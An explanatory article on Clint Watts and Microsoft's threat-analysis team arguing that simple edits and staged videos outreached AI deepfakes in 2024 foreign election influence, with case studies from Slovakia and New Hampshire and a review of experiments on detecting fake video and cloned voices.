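# Clint Watts on why generative AI mattered less to foreign election influence in 2024 than feared

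## Who Clint Watts is and how the assessment took shape

Clint Watts is an American national security analyst who led the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) through the 2024 election year. MTAC tracks influence operations, which are organised efforts, open or covert, by Russia, Iran, China and other states to shape what a foreign public believes or does. In March and April 2024, Watts and his team argued that the flood of convincing AI-made candidate videos many people expected that year had not happened. Foreign propagandists were using generative AI (software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in training data), but their simplest edits were spreading further than their synthetic videos. Watts worried more about fake audio than fake video, and thought AI mostly helped propagandists do what they already did.

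Watts was responding to the fear that a foreign state would release a video so lifelike that many voters would believe a candidate had said or done something that never happened. Hillary Clinton voiced this fear at the Columbia University event where Watts first set out his view, according to a transcript published by Aspen Digital, the event's co-host. Clinton recalled that people who made fake videos of her during the 2016 campaign had to hire a lookalike and film the woman from behind. Now, she said, they could use her own face, and viewers would have no way to tell.

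### Terms

A fully synthetic deepfake is a video or recording that AI generates entirely, or almost entirely, to show a person saying or doing something that never happened. AI-enhanced content adds an AI-made part to authentic or human-made material, such as a cloned voice over real footage. A cheapfake, or shallow fake, can be made without AI, by using ordinary editing software to put a false caption under a photograph or paste a broadcaster's logo on it. In a staged video, a paid or recruited person acts out a false story, with or without AI. Reach means how many people see or share an item, whether or not they believe it or vote differently because of it.

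American officials also distinguish election influence from election interference. In Microsoft's *Protecting Election 2024 from foreign malign influence* (2023), MTAC adopted both definitions from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Influence covers anything a foreign government or its agents do, openly or in secret, to affect a US election, whether they target candidates, parties, voters' preferences or the political process. Interference is the part of influence that targets the technical side of an election, such as voter registration, so an attack on the registration rolls counts as interference but a fake video of a candidate does not. Some operations involve both. In 2020 an Iranian group used voter details from a breached registration database to make it look as though someone had cast fraudulent ballots.

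Watts's argument about AI concerns influence in the broad sense and has little to do with attacks on voting systems. Everyday usage is looser than the definitions, including at Microsoft. Watts's April 2024 blog post has "election interference" in its headline, though the text is mostly about propaganda.

### From counterterrorism to Microsoft

Watts graduated from the US Military Academy at West Point, served as an infantry officer and then joined the FBI as a special agent on a counterterrorism task force. He was later executive officer of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. He turned to Russia at the start of 2014, when he and his colleagues, working from home with an Excel spreadsheet, came across their first Russian account posing as an American. He then studied some 7,000 pro-Trump accounts over two and a half years with Andrew Weisburd and J.M. Berger. The three published the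 work as "Trolling for Trump" shortly before the 2016 election, and in March 2017 Watts testified on Russian interference before the Senate Intelligence Committee. He told the Columbia audience that technology companies had called him an idiot when he warned them that the Russians were going after the election.

Watts had meanwhile founded Miburo, a consultancy that detected foreign influence operations. According to the Milken Institute's short biography *Clint Watts*, Microsoft bought Miburo in July 2022 and put him in charge of its team, then called the Digital Threat Analysis Center. The team had its present name by November 2023.

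Whether Watts still runs it as of December 2026 is unclear. The Council of Europe's undated biography, *Clint Watts*, describes the post in the present tense, but the latest entry under his name on Microsoft's policy blog is from 23 October 2024.

### The team and its log

In March 2024 MTAC had 30 people, most of them in New York, and its analysts worked in 15 languages. They were following 70 "activity sets" tied to Russia. An activity set is roughly a cluster of accounts, sites and channels that analysts trace to one operator. Ten years earlier, Watts was tracking two sets. He offered the numbers as a measure of how much Russian operations had grown, though some of the increase must come from having 30 people to look for them.

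MTAC explained in Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024) how one of the Russian groups, which it calls Storm-1516, spreads false stories. First, a supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist tells the story on a video channel the group created for the purpose. Websites that look independent then cover it as news. Some are based in the Middle East and Africa, and others have American-sounding names such as DC Weekly. After some days or weeks, Americans start to repost the story, probably without knowing where it came from.

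The material analysts monitored had also changed. Watts said at Columbia that in 2016 the team's monitoring list consisted of Twitter and Facebook accounts that linked to blog posts. By 2020 most of the links went to YouTube, and by 2024 a list for any of these actors would be all video. So the propagandists were already using the medium that people feared AI would corrupt, and Watts could compare their synthetic videos with many ordinary ones.

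The comparison is based on a log that MTAC began around the end of June 2023, nine months before the Columbia talk, to record how foreign states were using AI in their campaigns. Its analysts worked with three other Microsoft groups, including the Responsible AI team, to find cases, sort them and analyse them by type of manipulation. In September 2024 Watts told the Billington CyberSecurity Summit that the team had logged hundreds of instances in 14 months, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

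Microsoft has published conclusions and examples from this work, but the April 2024 report gives no total, breakdown by type or view counts, so readers can't recompute its comparisons. The log also includes only what the analysts noticed. A faked phone call is much harder to notice than a public post, which is a problem for the view that fakes are more dangerous in private settings.

Foreign governments' use of AI to make fake online content kept rising after the election. Microsoft counted more than 200 cases in July 2025, over twice as many as in July 2024, according to TokenRing (2025). These counts don't measure how many people saw the material, which is what Watts's claim was about.

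### The 2020 article

Watts had put half of his 2024 view in print four years earlier. On 11 September 2020, he and Tim Hwang, a researcher who worked on online influence operations, published an opinion piece in The Washington Post titled *Deepfakes are coming for American democracy. Here's how we can prepare*. It opened with two videos that had circulated on 30 August. Steve Scalise, a House Republican leader, had shared one with a misleading edit that distorted Joe Biden's views on defunding the police. Dan Scavino, the White House social media director, had posted the other, which was doctored to make Biden appear to fall asleep during a television interview.

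Watts and Hwang observed that both videos were cheapfakes, which cost little and take no special skill to make, and that deepfakes were not yet playing a major role online. They added that because cheapfakes are often obvious, the people who spread them can pass them off as satire or a joke.

The headline still said deepfakes were coming, and the remedies were meant for a serious threat. According to Democracy Digest's summary, universities, platforms and civil society groups would run a shared warning system, which Watts and Hwang likened to an air-raid siren, to alert the public when a large manipulation campaign was under way. Volunteers in each region, whom they called "disinformation field medics", would watch local social media and answer hoaxes quickly, with help from libraries and local journalists. Because influencers with large followings had spread the recent fakes, platforms would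 warn such people in advance, then suspend or remove those who persisted.

In a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hwang had himself asked why a disinformation campaign would bother with deepfakes when cruder material is sometimes equally effective. He still concluded that tailored deepfakes made by technically skilled actors would be the greater threat over time.

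Scientists told NPR much the same during that campaign. In *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?*, they said the feared deepfakes had not appeared in politics, largely because misleading text, doctored photographs and selective edits still worked so well. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and the alarm returned, one American presidential election had already passed without the predicted deepfakes. But the price and quality of the tools had changed, so it was reasonable to ask whether the same explanation would still hold.

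### The November 2023 report

MTAC published its first report on the 2024 election on 8 November 2023. The report is a general forecast of what Russia, Iran and China might do, and it discusses generative AI in one paragraph, as the last of three Russian trends. Later accounts often wrongly cite it as the source of Watts's view on deepfakes.

First, MTAC expected Russian actors to reuse accounts and outlets that already had an American audience. Second, parts of the network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late owner of the Internet Research Agency "troll farm", were still active, though MTAC could not say for how long. Generative AI came last in the assessment. Since at least July 2023, Russia-affiliated actors had been publishing videos that imitated the coverage of real news organisations to discredit Ukraine and to blame Ukraine and the United States for the war in Gaza. Microsoft called this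 material "increasingly sophisticated" and expected the actors' tradecraft to improve as the technology did.

The November 2023 report does not rank cheapfakes above deepfakes, or audio above video. If anything, its one forecast about AI points the other way, towards better fakes as the election approached. The confusion may come partly from Microsoft's page about MTAC, which now captions the report as an account of how AI and deepfakes shaped the threats to the 2024 election, although the report was published the year before.

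Watts had mainly gained more evidence between the first report in November and the talk in March. The log was about four months old when the report appeared and nine months old at the time of the talk. In those months Taiwan had voted, and New Hampshire voters had received robocalls that used a clone of President Biden's voice.

### March and April 2024

Watts gave his full assessment on 28 March 2024, at the event on AI and the year's elections that Columbia's Institute of Global Politics held with Aspen Digital. He shared a panel with Yasmin Green of Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on threats to open societies, and David Agranovich, who directed Meta's work against influence operations. Watts said that a few of the fakes in 2024 would be deep and most would be shallow, and that "the simplest manipulations will travel the furthest on the internet". He then named five factors that determine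 how dangerous a fake is: whether people see or hear it in public or in private, the medium, the mix of real and fake material, the timing, and how well the audience knows the person shown.

MTAC put the same view in writing on 17 April, in its second election report. The report names no author, but Watts signed the blog post that announced it. Microsoft wrote that the idea of polished synthetic videos deceiving the masses or sowing general confusion "has not borne out". It said states' AI content had rarely reached many people, and MTAC had seen it really fool an audience in only a few cases. The same five factors appear as headings, in a new order: AI-enhanced over AI-generated content, audio over video, private over public settings, times of crisis and breaking news, and lesser-known over well-known people.

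At Columbia, Watts said the simplest manipulations would travel furthest, which is a claim about reach. In the April report, the claim is that they would probably "have the most impact", which is larger and harder to check. The meaning of "shallow" also changed. Watts's example at Columbia was a picture with a real news organisation's logo added, which takes no AI, but in Microsoft's blog post, *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start*, the word describes AI-enhanced content. Readers who think Watts said AI made no difference have probably missed this second use.

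Watts presented all of this as provisional. In March, with the election still months away, he told the Columbia audience that the deepfake videos were "not great yet" and that all of it would change. MTAC gave a similar caution near the end of the April report, writing that if someone did launch a sophisticated deepfake at the November election, the tool used to make it had probably not reached the market yet.

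## Why simple edits were said to beat fully synthetic video

Cheapfakes, staged videos, AI-enhanced content and fully synthetic deepfakes differ in how much of the content AI has made. A cheapfake needs no AI. In autumn 2024, for example, a Russian group that Microsoft calls Storm-1679 was posting videos that imitated Fox News, the FBI and Wired magazine, according to Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024). Storm-1516, another Russian group, staged a video in which an actor claimed that Kamala Harris had paralysed a girl in a hit-and-run accident in 2011. Other Russian operators made an AI-enhanced video in which an artificial Harris voice says that Donald Trump would not "even die with dignity". The well-known deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, surrendering to Russia is an example of fully synthetic video.

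The categories overlap, and Watts's explanation fits some better than others. A staged video is as fabricated as a deepfake, but it can be made with a phone and a willing performer. Data & Society's *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* counts the use of lookalikes as a cheap fake. Microsoft called the Harris voice video both "AI-enhanced" and a "deepfake".

### Errors, cost and borrowed logos

Watts first argues that a fully synthetic video gives viewers more to find fault with. The face, gestures and voice all have to be right, and one slip can give it away. By April 2024 synthetic videos of Zelensky and Vladimir Putin had become routine. Microsoft wrote that they used quite sophisticated technology but were still unconvincing because nearly everything in them was fabricated. A small change to real footage keeps the real person and room, so viewers have much less to catch. MTAC added that mixing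 real and synthetic material was also cheaper and simpler.

The April report's main evidence is that false stories carrying the logo of a real news organisation drew several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video MTAC had assessed. This is a strong claim because it covers even the most successful of those videos. But it is unclear whether the comparison is with typical logo stories or only the popular ones, and it leaves out AI-enhanced content.

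Adding a logo keeps the edit small, but it also makes a story look as if it comes from a news organisation that readers already trust. A deepfake of a politician has no such endorsement unless someone adds one, so some of the advantage of the logo stories may come from the trusted name.

### Russian and Chinese methods

In September 2024 Watts told the Billington CyberSecurity Summit that every Russian actor his team followed had tried deepfakes and then "moved back to bread and butter, small video manipulations", according to Breaking Defense's *Deepfakes deepfail*. Watts thought language models helped propagandists most by producing text in foreign languages. AI voice-overs were less common, and video was hard because the tools did not yet capture how people in a particular culture look and behave. One Russian campaign added AI to the old method of propaganda films by using an imitation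 of Tom Cruise's voice to narrate a fake documentary attacking the Paris Olympics.

Watts did not think volume alone mattered much. He said AI let propagandists make more of everything but did not make it good, and that he had never seen an AI come up with a story that stays with people.

The Russian retreat was only partial. That same month, in Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024), MTAC named Volga Flood, a propaganda enterprise better known as Rybar, among the leading Russian groups using AI to do more than their staff could alone. The Harris voice video appeared within weeks of Watts's talk.

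Chinese groups used AI more heavily. Watts said this was because China has plenty of AI tools but fewer operatives who have lived abroad and understand foreign audiences, so it uses the tools to compensate. Before Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, a Beijing-backed group that Microsoft then called Storm-1376 posted a recording, probably AI-generated, in which Terry Gou, who had left the race in November, appeared to endorse another candidate. The group also spread AI-made memes accusing William Lai, the candidate Beijing opposed, of embezzlement, and used AI-generated newsreaders to claim that he had fathered illegitimate children. Microsoft said it had never before seen a state-backed group use AI-made content to try to sway a foreign election.

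Lai won, and Techdirt's *Microsoft Warns That China Wants To Use AI To Disrupt Elections* (2024) criticised Microsoft for saying so little about why the campaign had failed. The Gou recording failed partly because YouTube removed it before many people had heard it, so its low reach is weak evidence of how convincing it was.

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed 35 people in Taiwan around the time of the vote, including fact-checkers, journalists and officials. The interviewees had expected deceptive deepfakes but saw few. They considered deception one part of a wider effort to make certain narratives look more common than they were. AI was useful for working across languages and formats, and for varying a post's wording so that copies looked like the work of different people.

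This supports Watts's view that AI mostly assists familiar methods, though the lead researcher also works at Microsoft, in its research division. Daepp and colleagues attribute the rarity of deepfakes more to fear of lawsuits and damaged reputations than to cost and quality, the usual explanations. They rely largely on evidence from political consultants and influencers in India. Covert foreign operators have much less reason to fear lawsuits or damaged reputations.

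The Chinese groups Storm-1852 and Taizi Flood both targeted Americans. Taizi Flood, which Microsoft previously called Storm-1376, used AI heavily. Storm-1852 made short videos mocking President Biden, and some drew hundreds of thousands of views, according to Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024). Taizi Flood's campaigns drew far fewer. But Storm-1852 also worked to build an audience by replying to comments, running polls and organising groups of accounts to follow one another. That work may explain its success as much as the videos do.

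### The Harris videos

In the August report, MTAC wrote that nearly all the actors it tracked had tried AI content, and that many had gone back to simple manipulations, misdescribed material and trusted logos. It said generative AI had "limited to no impact" where Russian and Chinese groups had used it. The Russian example was "Hold the Line", a 30-second video, generated entirely by AI, in which a horde of zombie immigrants gathers at the southern US border. Hardly anyone could have mistaken it for real footage, so its failure is weak evidence about deepfakes meant to deceive.

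Watts's strongest cases came after Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. Russian efforts had gained little traction until late August and early September, when Storm-1516 released the hit-and-run video and another that appeared to show Harris supporters attacking someone who had been at a Trump rally. It spread the hit-and-run story through a website it had set up only days before, which posed as a San Francisco news outlet. Watts told Fortune (2024) that people get more heated as an election approaches and take in information from sources they don't know.

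Microsoft's October report set the hit-and-run video against the AI-enhanced Harris video and concluded that traditional techniques had "much more impact and reach". These are the reach figures Microsoft gave for the main videos:

| Video | Kind | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a supposed Trump supporter | Staged | Millions of views |
| Harris and the hit-and-run | Staged | Millions of impressions |
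| Harris and the rhinoceros | Staged | No figure |
| Accusation against Tim Walz | Disputed | Nearly 5 million views on X in under 24 hours |
| Harris on Trump and "dignity" | AI-enhanced | Tens of thousands of views on X |
| "Hold the Line" | Fully synthetic | No figure |

The figures are rough. An impression means only that an item appeared on someone's screen, so the hit-and-run total isn't directly comparable with views on X. Microsoft's blog post *Russian election interference efforts focus on the Harris-Walz campaign* (2024) said that both September videos had drawn millions of views, but the full report of the same date made that claim only about the attack video.

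Staging a video did not guarantee an audience either. In the rhinoceros video, a man posing as a park ranger accuses Harris of killing an endangered animal in Zambia. MTAC called it clearly scripted and unconvincing. Microsoft (2024) said in its October report that most of the recent videos about Harris and Walz had received minimal engagement by then.

The video about Walz, Harris's running mate, is harder to classify. In it, a man presenting himself as a former student accuses Walz of sexual assault. MTAC attributed the video to Storm-1516 with moderate confidence and saw signs of manipulation, but researchers disagreed about what kind and how much. If AI produced the speaker's face or voice, one of the most-watched Russian fakes of the campaign counts against Watts's comparison.

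Even the clear successes don't fit his explanation very well. The hit-and-run story wasn't a small edit to authentic material. Its advantages were that it showed a real person's face and that viewers didn't know the speaker, so they couldn't compare her with older footage. MTAC itself thought Storm-1516's strength was building a superficial trail of evidence to support a sensational story. The "dignity" video had the AI-made voice that Watts considered more dangerous than full synthesis, but it reached few people. These cases are better evidence that propagandists could do without AI than that a little AI works best.

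### What the view counts leave out

Reach depends heavily on distribution. Storm-1679 had posted its videos on Russian-language Telegram channels for more than a year. In September 2024 it moved to X and shifted its focus to Harris, and its videos there drew more engagement than those on Telegram, even though it was still imitating news outlets. Storm-1516 sometimes reached a much larger English-speaking audience because staff of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik promoted its stories. Topic also matters, since an accusation that a candidate left a child paralysed is bigger news than a crude remark about an opponent.

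The number of attempts can also distort the comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that propagandists post 1,000 simple edits and 20 deepfakes in a year, and that each edit has a 1% chance of going viral and each deepfake a 5% chance. On average, 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 edits and 20 × 0.05 = 1 deepfake will go viral. An analyst who looks only at the viral posts will see ten times as many edits as deepfakes, even though each deepfake was five times as likely to go viral.

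Watts's argument depends on cost, as the same figures show. If a deepfake takes fifty times as much work as an edit, the two batches cost the same, and a propagandist who makes only edits gets ten times as many hits for the money. Once a deepfake costs less than five times as much as an edit, deepfakes get more hits for the money. Watts could therefore have been right about what worked in 2024 because deepfakes were too expensive, which cheaper tools would change.

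MTAC's comparison with "any" synthetic video also doesn't account for how many items of each kind there were. If 1,000 simple edits and 20 deepfakes were equally likely to attract viewers, the most popular edit would usually get more views than the most popular deepfake. A fair test would need the number of items of each kind and the full range of their view counts, which Microsoft did not include in its election reports.

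### Experiments on deepfakes and cheaper fakes

In experiments, researchers choose who sees each item, so distribution is not a factor, and then measure whether those people believe it. Experiments therefore test Watts's explanation more directly than his claim about reach.

The largest comparison of deepfakes with other media is *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger. They surveyed 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024). Participants read an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a skit by an impersonator. The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the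 text 42%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

In a second task, the same people sorted real clips from deepfakes in a feed of eight videos. About 89% spotted a deepfake of Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21% spotted one in which Hillary Clinton makes an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan. This fits the idea that modest fakes are hard to catch. But both clips were deepfakes, and the Clinton clip was modest because of its claim, which had little to do with how much of the video was synthetic.

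Two later studies compared deepfakes with cheapfakes directly. In experiments for *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (2024), participants found deepfakes less credible than cheapfakes with a similar anti-immigration message, and neither was more credible than plain text. For *Beyond Credibility* (2025), Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler showed 802 Austrians one of four versions of an interview with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw the real video with an accurate caption, and another saw it with a caption claiming that she would welcome only Christian refugees from Ukraine. The cheapfake kept that caption and added audio spliced in from other interviews. For the deepfake, a voice imitator recorded a new statement and an app changed von der Leyen's lips to match.

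Participants rated the deepfake about one point less credible than the real video on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less credible than the cheapfake. Yet both fakes left people more convinced than the real interview did that she favoured Christian refugees, which shows that a fake can change minds even when people find it hard to believe. Only the deepfake group rated her integrity significantly lower than the real-video group did, at 3.54 out of seven compared with 4.06. The cheapfake group's rating of 3.75 was not significantly different from either, so the study does not show that deepfakes do more damage than cheapfakes.

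This deepfake was a real interview with altered lips and a human impersonator's voice. In MTAC's terms, it is closer to AI-enhanced content than to fully synthetic video, so the study is an awkward test of Watts's ranking. The kind of fake he thought more convincing was found less credible than the cheapfake.

Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, described an Irish study in which deepfakes created by an undergraduate student made viewers less willing to vote for the politicians shown. But the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than the same claims in text.

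More recent work has not found a general advantage for AI either. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans false claims about the Ukraine war or the missing airliner MH370, presented as text, AI-generated still images or real video taken out of context. Participants found the real video more credible than the text for the Ukraine claims but not for the MH370 claims, and they rarely found the AI images more credible than the text or the video. The study did not test AI-generated video.

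Overall, the experiments give little reason to think that deepfakes are more believable than simpler fakes, but the evidence that deepfakes do less harm is much less clear.

### Quantity and quality at DC Weekly

DC Weekly, one of the websites that carried Storm-1516's stories, posed as an American news outlet. It offers a test of Watts's remark that more output isn't better output. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023 for *Generative propaganda*. Until 20 September, its operators copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and from RT. After that, they had a language model rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. One article published on 20 September carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. In other articles, the operators accidentally left in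 their instructions to use a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. They also used the model to score possible source articles for importance.

The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues took their baseline from earlier, busier months because production had dropped just before the switch. The site's articles also spread over more topics, raising average entropy, a measure of that spread, from 0.29 to 0.45. The model could translate Russian articles and give mainstream English ones a partisan slant, which is close to what Watts considered the most valuable use of the technology.

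To check quality, the researchers had 880 American adults read articles about the Ukraine war from a set of ten published before the switch and ten after. Both groups of articles made readers more likely to agree with their main claims. The older articles were slightly but not significantly more persuasive, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods, even though the operators were producing more than twice as many articles after the switch. Other things may have changed at DC Weekly at the same time, and the survey covered only one topic.

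That qualifies Watts's remark without quite contradicting it. The rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper when it published an invented story, and a large number of articles helps with that even if none is memorable. The most successful invented story, that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress. The rewritten articles also make it harder to separate the effects of old methods from those of AI, since a false story that spread from a staged video could owe some of its credibility to a website that a language model had filled.

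## Why fake audio and private settings worried Watts more

Watts considered fake audio a bigger danger than fake video. At Columbia he said that text is the easiest to generate but hard to get anyone to read, and that people like video but it is the hardest to make. According to Aspen Digital's transcript, he called audio "the one we should be worried about" because it is easier to make than video and gives people less to judge it by.

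Cloning a voice takes fewer recordings than imitating a whole person on video, so a propagandist can do it to many more people. It also takes less processing power, according to Microsoft's April report. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that cost as little as $5 a month. They gave it only each person's responses to two prompts.

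Someone listening to fake audio has no face, movement or background to check. Watts thought listeners also excuse a voice that sounds odd, because people often sound odd on the phone.

### Setting, timing and familiarity

Setting, timing and familiarity were also among Watts's five factors. Microsoft wrote that AI audio had been more effective "in large part because of the setting". Watts told the Billington summit that people in crowds were very good at detecting deepfakes. "It's when they're alone that they tend to get duped," he said, according to The Washington Times.

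Crowds are good at spotting fakes partly because one knowledgeable person can inform everyone else. Suppose one viewer in 1,000 would recognise the old footage behind a deepfake. Someone who receives the video in a private message has a 0.1% chance of recognising it. If 5,000 people see it in public, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. But this only works if there is an original to find. A cloned voice reading a new script has none, so even in public a crowd has less evidence for judging audio.

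Propagandists can also fake the crowd of people commenting online. Yasmin Green told the Columbia audience that young people in Jigsaw's research often read the comments before the article, to check whether it was fake news. Websites that used Jigsaw's comment-moderation tool were reporting artificial accounts that sold nothing and spread no falsehoods. Green thought these accounts were building a human-looking history for later use.

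Timing matters because people who are frightened, or following breaking news, believe things they would otherwise doubt. Watts's example was the false information that spread after a bridge collapsed in Baltimore that week. He added that exploiting such a moment takes staff, computing power and preparation, which favours states over lone hoaxers. Familiarity matters too, because voters have seen so much of a presidential candidate that they may notice a bad imitation, but few know how a local election worker looks or sounds.

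None of these conditions is specific to audio. The April report's example of a fake spread during a crisis was a set of AI-generated images that Chinese-linked accounts posted during the 2023 Maui wildfires. Video can deceive people in private too. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites a fraud in which a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. Fake audio can also fail in public, as the Harris "dignity" video did in autumn 2024 despite its cloned voice.

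### Slovakia, September 2023

Watts and Microsoft both cited a recording from Slovakia as evidence for the audio claim. On 28 September 2023, two days before the parliamentary election, a short video circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Savoia wrote in The Fulcrum that in another fake, Šimečka appeared to promise to raise the price of beer.

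The fake vote-rigging recording was not very good. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, described it as poor sound played over still photographs, with subtitles to make the words clear. Dominika Hajdu of GLOBSEC, a think tank founded in Bratislava, called it "quite a lousy audio" at the Columbia event and said careful listeners could tell it was fake.

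As far as anyone can tell, the video spread mostly in public. Štefan Harabin, a former head of the Supreme Court, forwarded it to his Telegram channel at 12:05, where more than 13,000 users saw it. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on two Facebook accounts at around three o'clock, where it drew about 50,000 views. The police issued a warning an hour later, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP published their findings shortly before ten that evening. One of them, Robert Barca, put the total at more than 100,000 views. The video also spread by chain email, where views are much harder to count.

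So this audio fake succeeded, but it is a poor example of private delivery. Quick public exposure didn't stop it. The familiarity condition would also lead one to expect an obscure target, and Šimečka wasn't one. The timing fits better, since the fake appeared during the silence period before the vote, when Slovak rules restrict election coverage. The story also suited its audience, as Kőváry Sólymos cited a survey in which up to 54% of voters feared election fraud.

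Šimečka's party lost to the party of Robert Fico, who opposed military aid to Ukraine, and some commentators called the vote the first election swung by deepfakes. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) disputed this in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, pointing to years of pro-Russian propaganda, widespread sympathy for Russia and very low trust in institutions. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election. Šimečka had led in the exit polls, but De Nadal and Jančárik thought those polls understated Fico's support because his distrustful voters were less willing to talk to pollsters.

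The exit polls are also weak evidence because people answer them after voting. If the recording had changed many votes, the polls should already have reflected that, so we can learn little about the recording from a gap between the polls and the result.

*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues the opposite, that AI-made falsehoods played a key role in getting disenchanted voters to turn out for Fico, but describes its analysis as speculative. De Nadal and Jančárik did not claim that the fake had no effect. They noted that encrypted messaging apps hide much of what circulates, and that prominent politicians had shared the recording, which may have made it more credible.

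### New Hampshire, January 2024

The Biden robocall is a much clearer case of private delivery. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, reconstructed the operation in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024).

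Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. An acquaintance, whom Barrington and colleagues identify as Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, made the recording with ElevenLabs for $150. Kramer sent a calling company a list of likely Democratic voters, and by 7:12 that evening the company had started 9,581 calls, though this figure doesn't show how many people listened to the message. Barrington and colleagues give a rougher estimate of tens of thousands of recipients.

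Kramer also falsified the caller ID, making the calls appear to come from the phone of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party chair who was helping run the campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot. He told investigators that people in New Hampshire were more likely to answer a local number. Falsifying the number didn't require AI, and a good human mimic could have read the script, so it is hard to say how much the cloned voice added.

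Sullivan complained to the state authorities the next morning, and national news organisations covered the calls that day. Kramer said he had chosen her partly for her media contacts, and that he wanted to show the need for rules on AI. A foreign operator trying to stay hidden would have little reason to put a prominent opponent's phone number on the call. The case shows how cheaply someone can reach thousands of people one at a time, but it is a poor guide to how long a more careful operation would go unnoticed.

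Nobody has shown that the call kept many people from voting. Kramer denied that it had suppressed turnout and pointed to Biden's wide win as a write-in candidate, according to Fortune, but a candidate can win easily even if some supporters stay home. In a later civil case, two of the calling companies accepted that the message "had the potential to intimidate voters", the League of Women Voters reported, which doesn't show that it lowered turnout. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. A jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

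### The same speeches as text, audio and video

The two cases mix the effect of sound with the effects of delivery, timing and content. Experiments can isolate the effect of sound by giving people the same speech in different forms. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) reports five such experiments, with 2,215 recruited participants.

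In the first, people judged 32 speeches by Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated. They were right 57% of the time with a transcript, 64% with silent video, 81% with audio and 86% with video and sound. In a later experiment, the fakes had computer-generated voices and participants weren't told whether their answers were correct. Accuracy fell to 65% for audio and 74% for video with sound. Both times, people did worse with audio alone than with video and sound, which fits Watts's argument.

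The gap was larger when nobody mentioned fakes. Groh and colleagues asked 200 people what came to mind after each item. Participants voiced suspicion about 32.4% of the fake videos and 6% of the real ones. For audio the figures were 13.0% and 8.6%, so participants were hardly more suspicious of fake voices than of real ones. This is the best experimental evidence for Watts's claim, because people who answer the phone or scroll through a feed are not usually looking for fakes. The setting was the same for both media, so at least part of the danger of fake audio came from the sound itself.

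In another of the experiments, participants heard speeches in either the president's own voice or an actor's and had to say which it was. They identified the actor about 85% of the time from audio alone, but only about 75% of the time when the actor's voice accompanied real footage of the president. Video helped people catch fakes in the other experiments because it had flaws, but the real footage made the false voice more believable.

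### Cloned voices since 2025

Newer studies confirm that voice clones are hard to recognise. Barrington and colleagues played clips to 300 people, who correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Another 304 people heard pairs of clips and were asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they said yes about 80% of the time. The second result matters more for a fake phone call, where the listener is wondering who is speaking and probably not whether the voice is artificial.

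Müller and Choong collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people in an online listening game. Players spotted 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021, but only 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial services. They had also become more suspicious of real recordings, recognising 64.1% of them, down from 72.7%. This complicates Watts's trust in crowds, because people who are quick to reject a fake may also reject a genuine recording. The players were volunteers who learned the answer after each clip, so they may have done better than people would in daily life.

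People did worse with scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI? (2026)*, participants correctly classified an average of six out of 16 clips, fewer than the eight expected from guessing.

Evidence on familiar voices is mixed. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people who heard a clone of a professor they knew recognised it as fake only 37% of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) suggests that clones may be less convincing to people who know the speaker well, but the study tested only unfamiliar voices. Watts's advice to worry about local election workers still makes sense, if only because fewer people could correct a fake of one.

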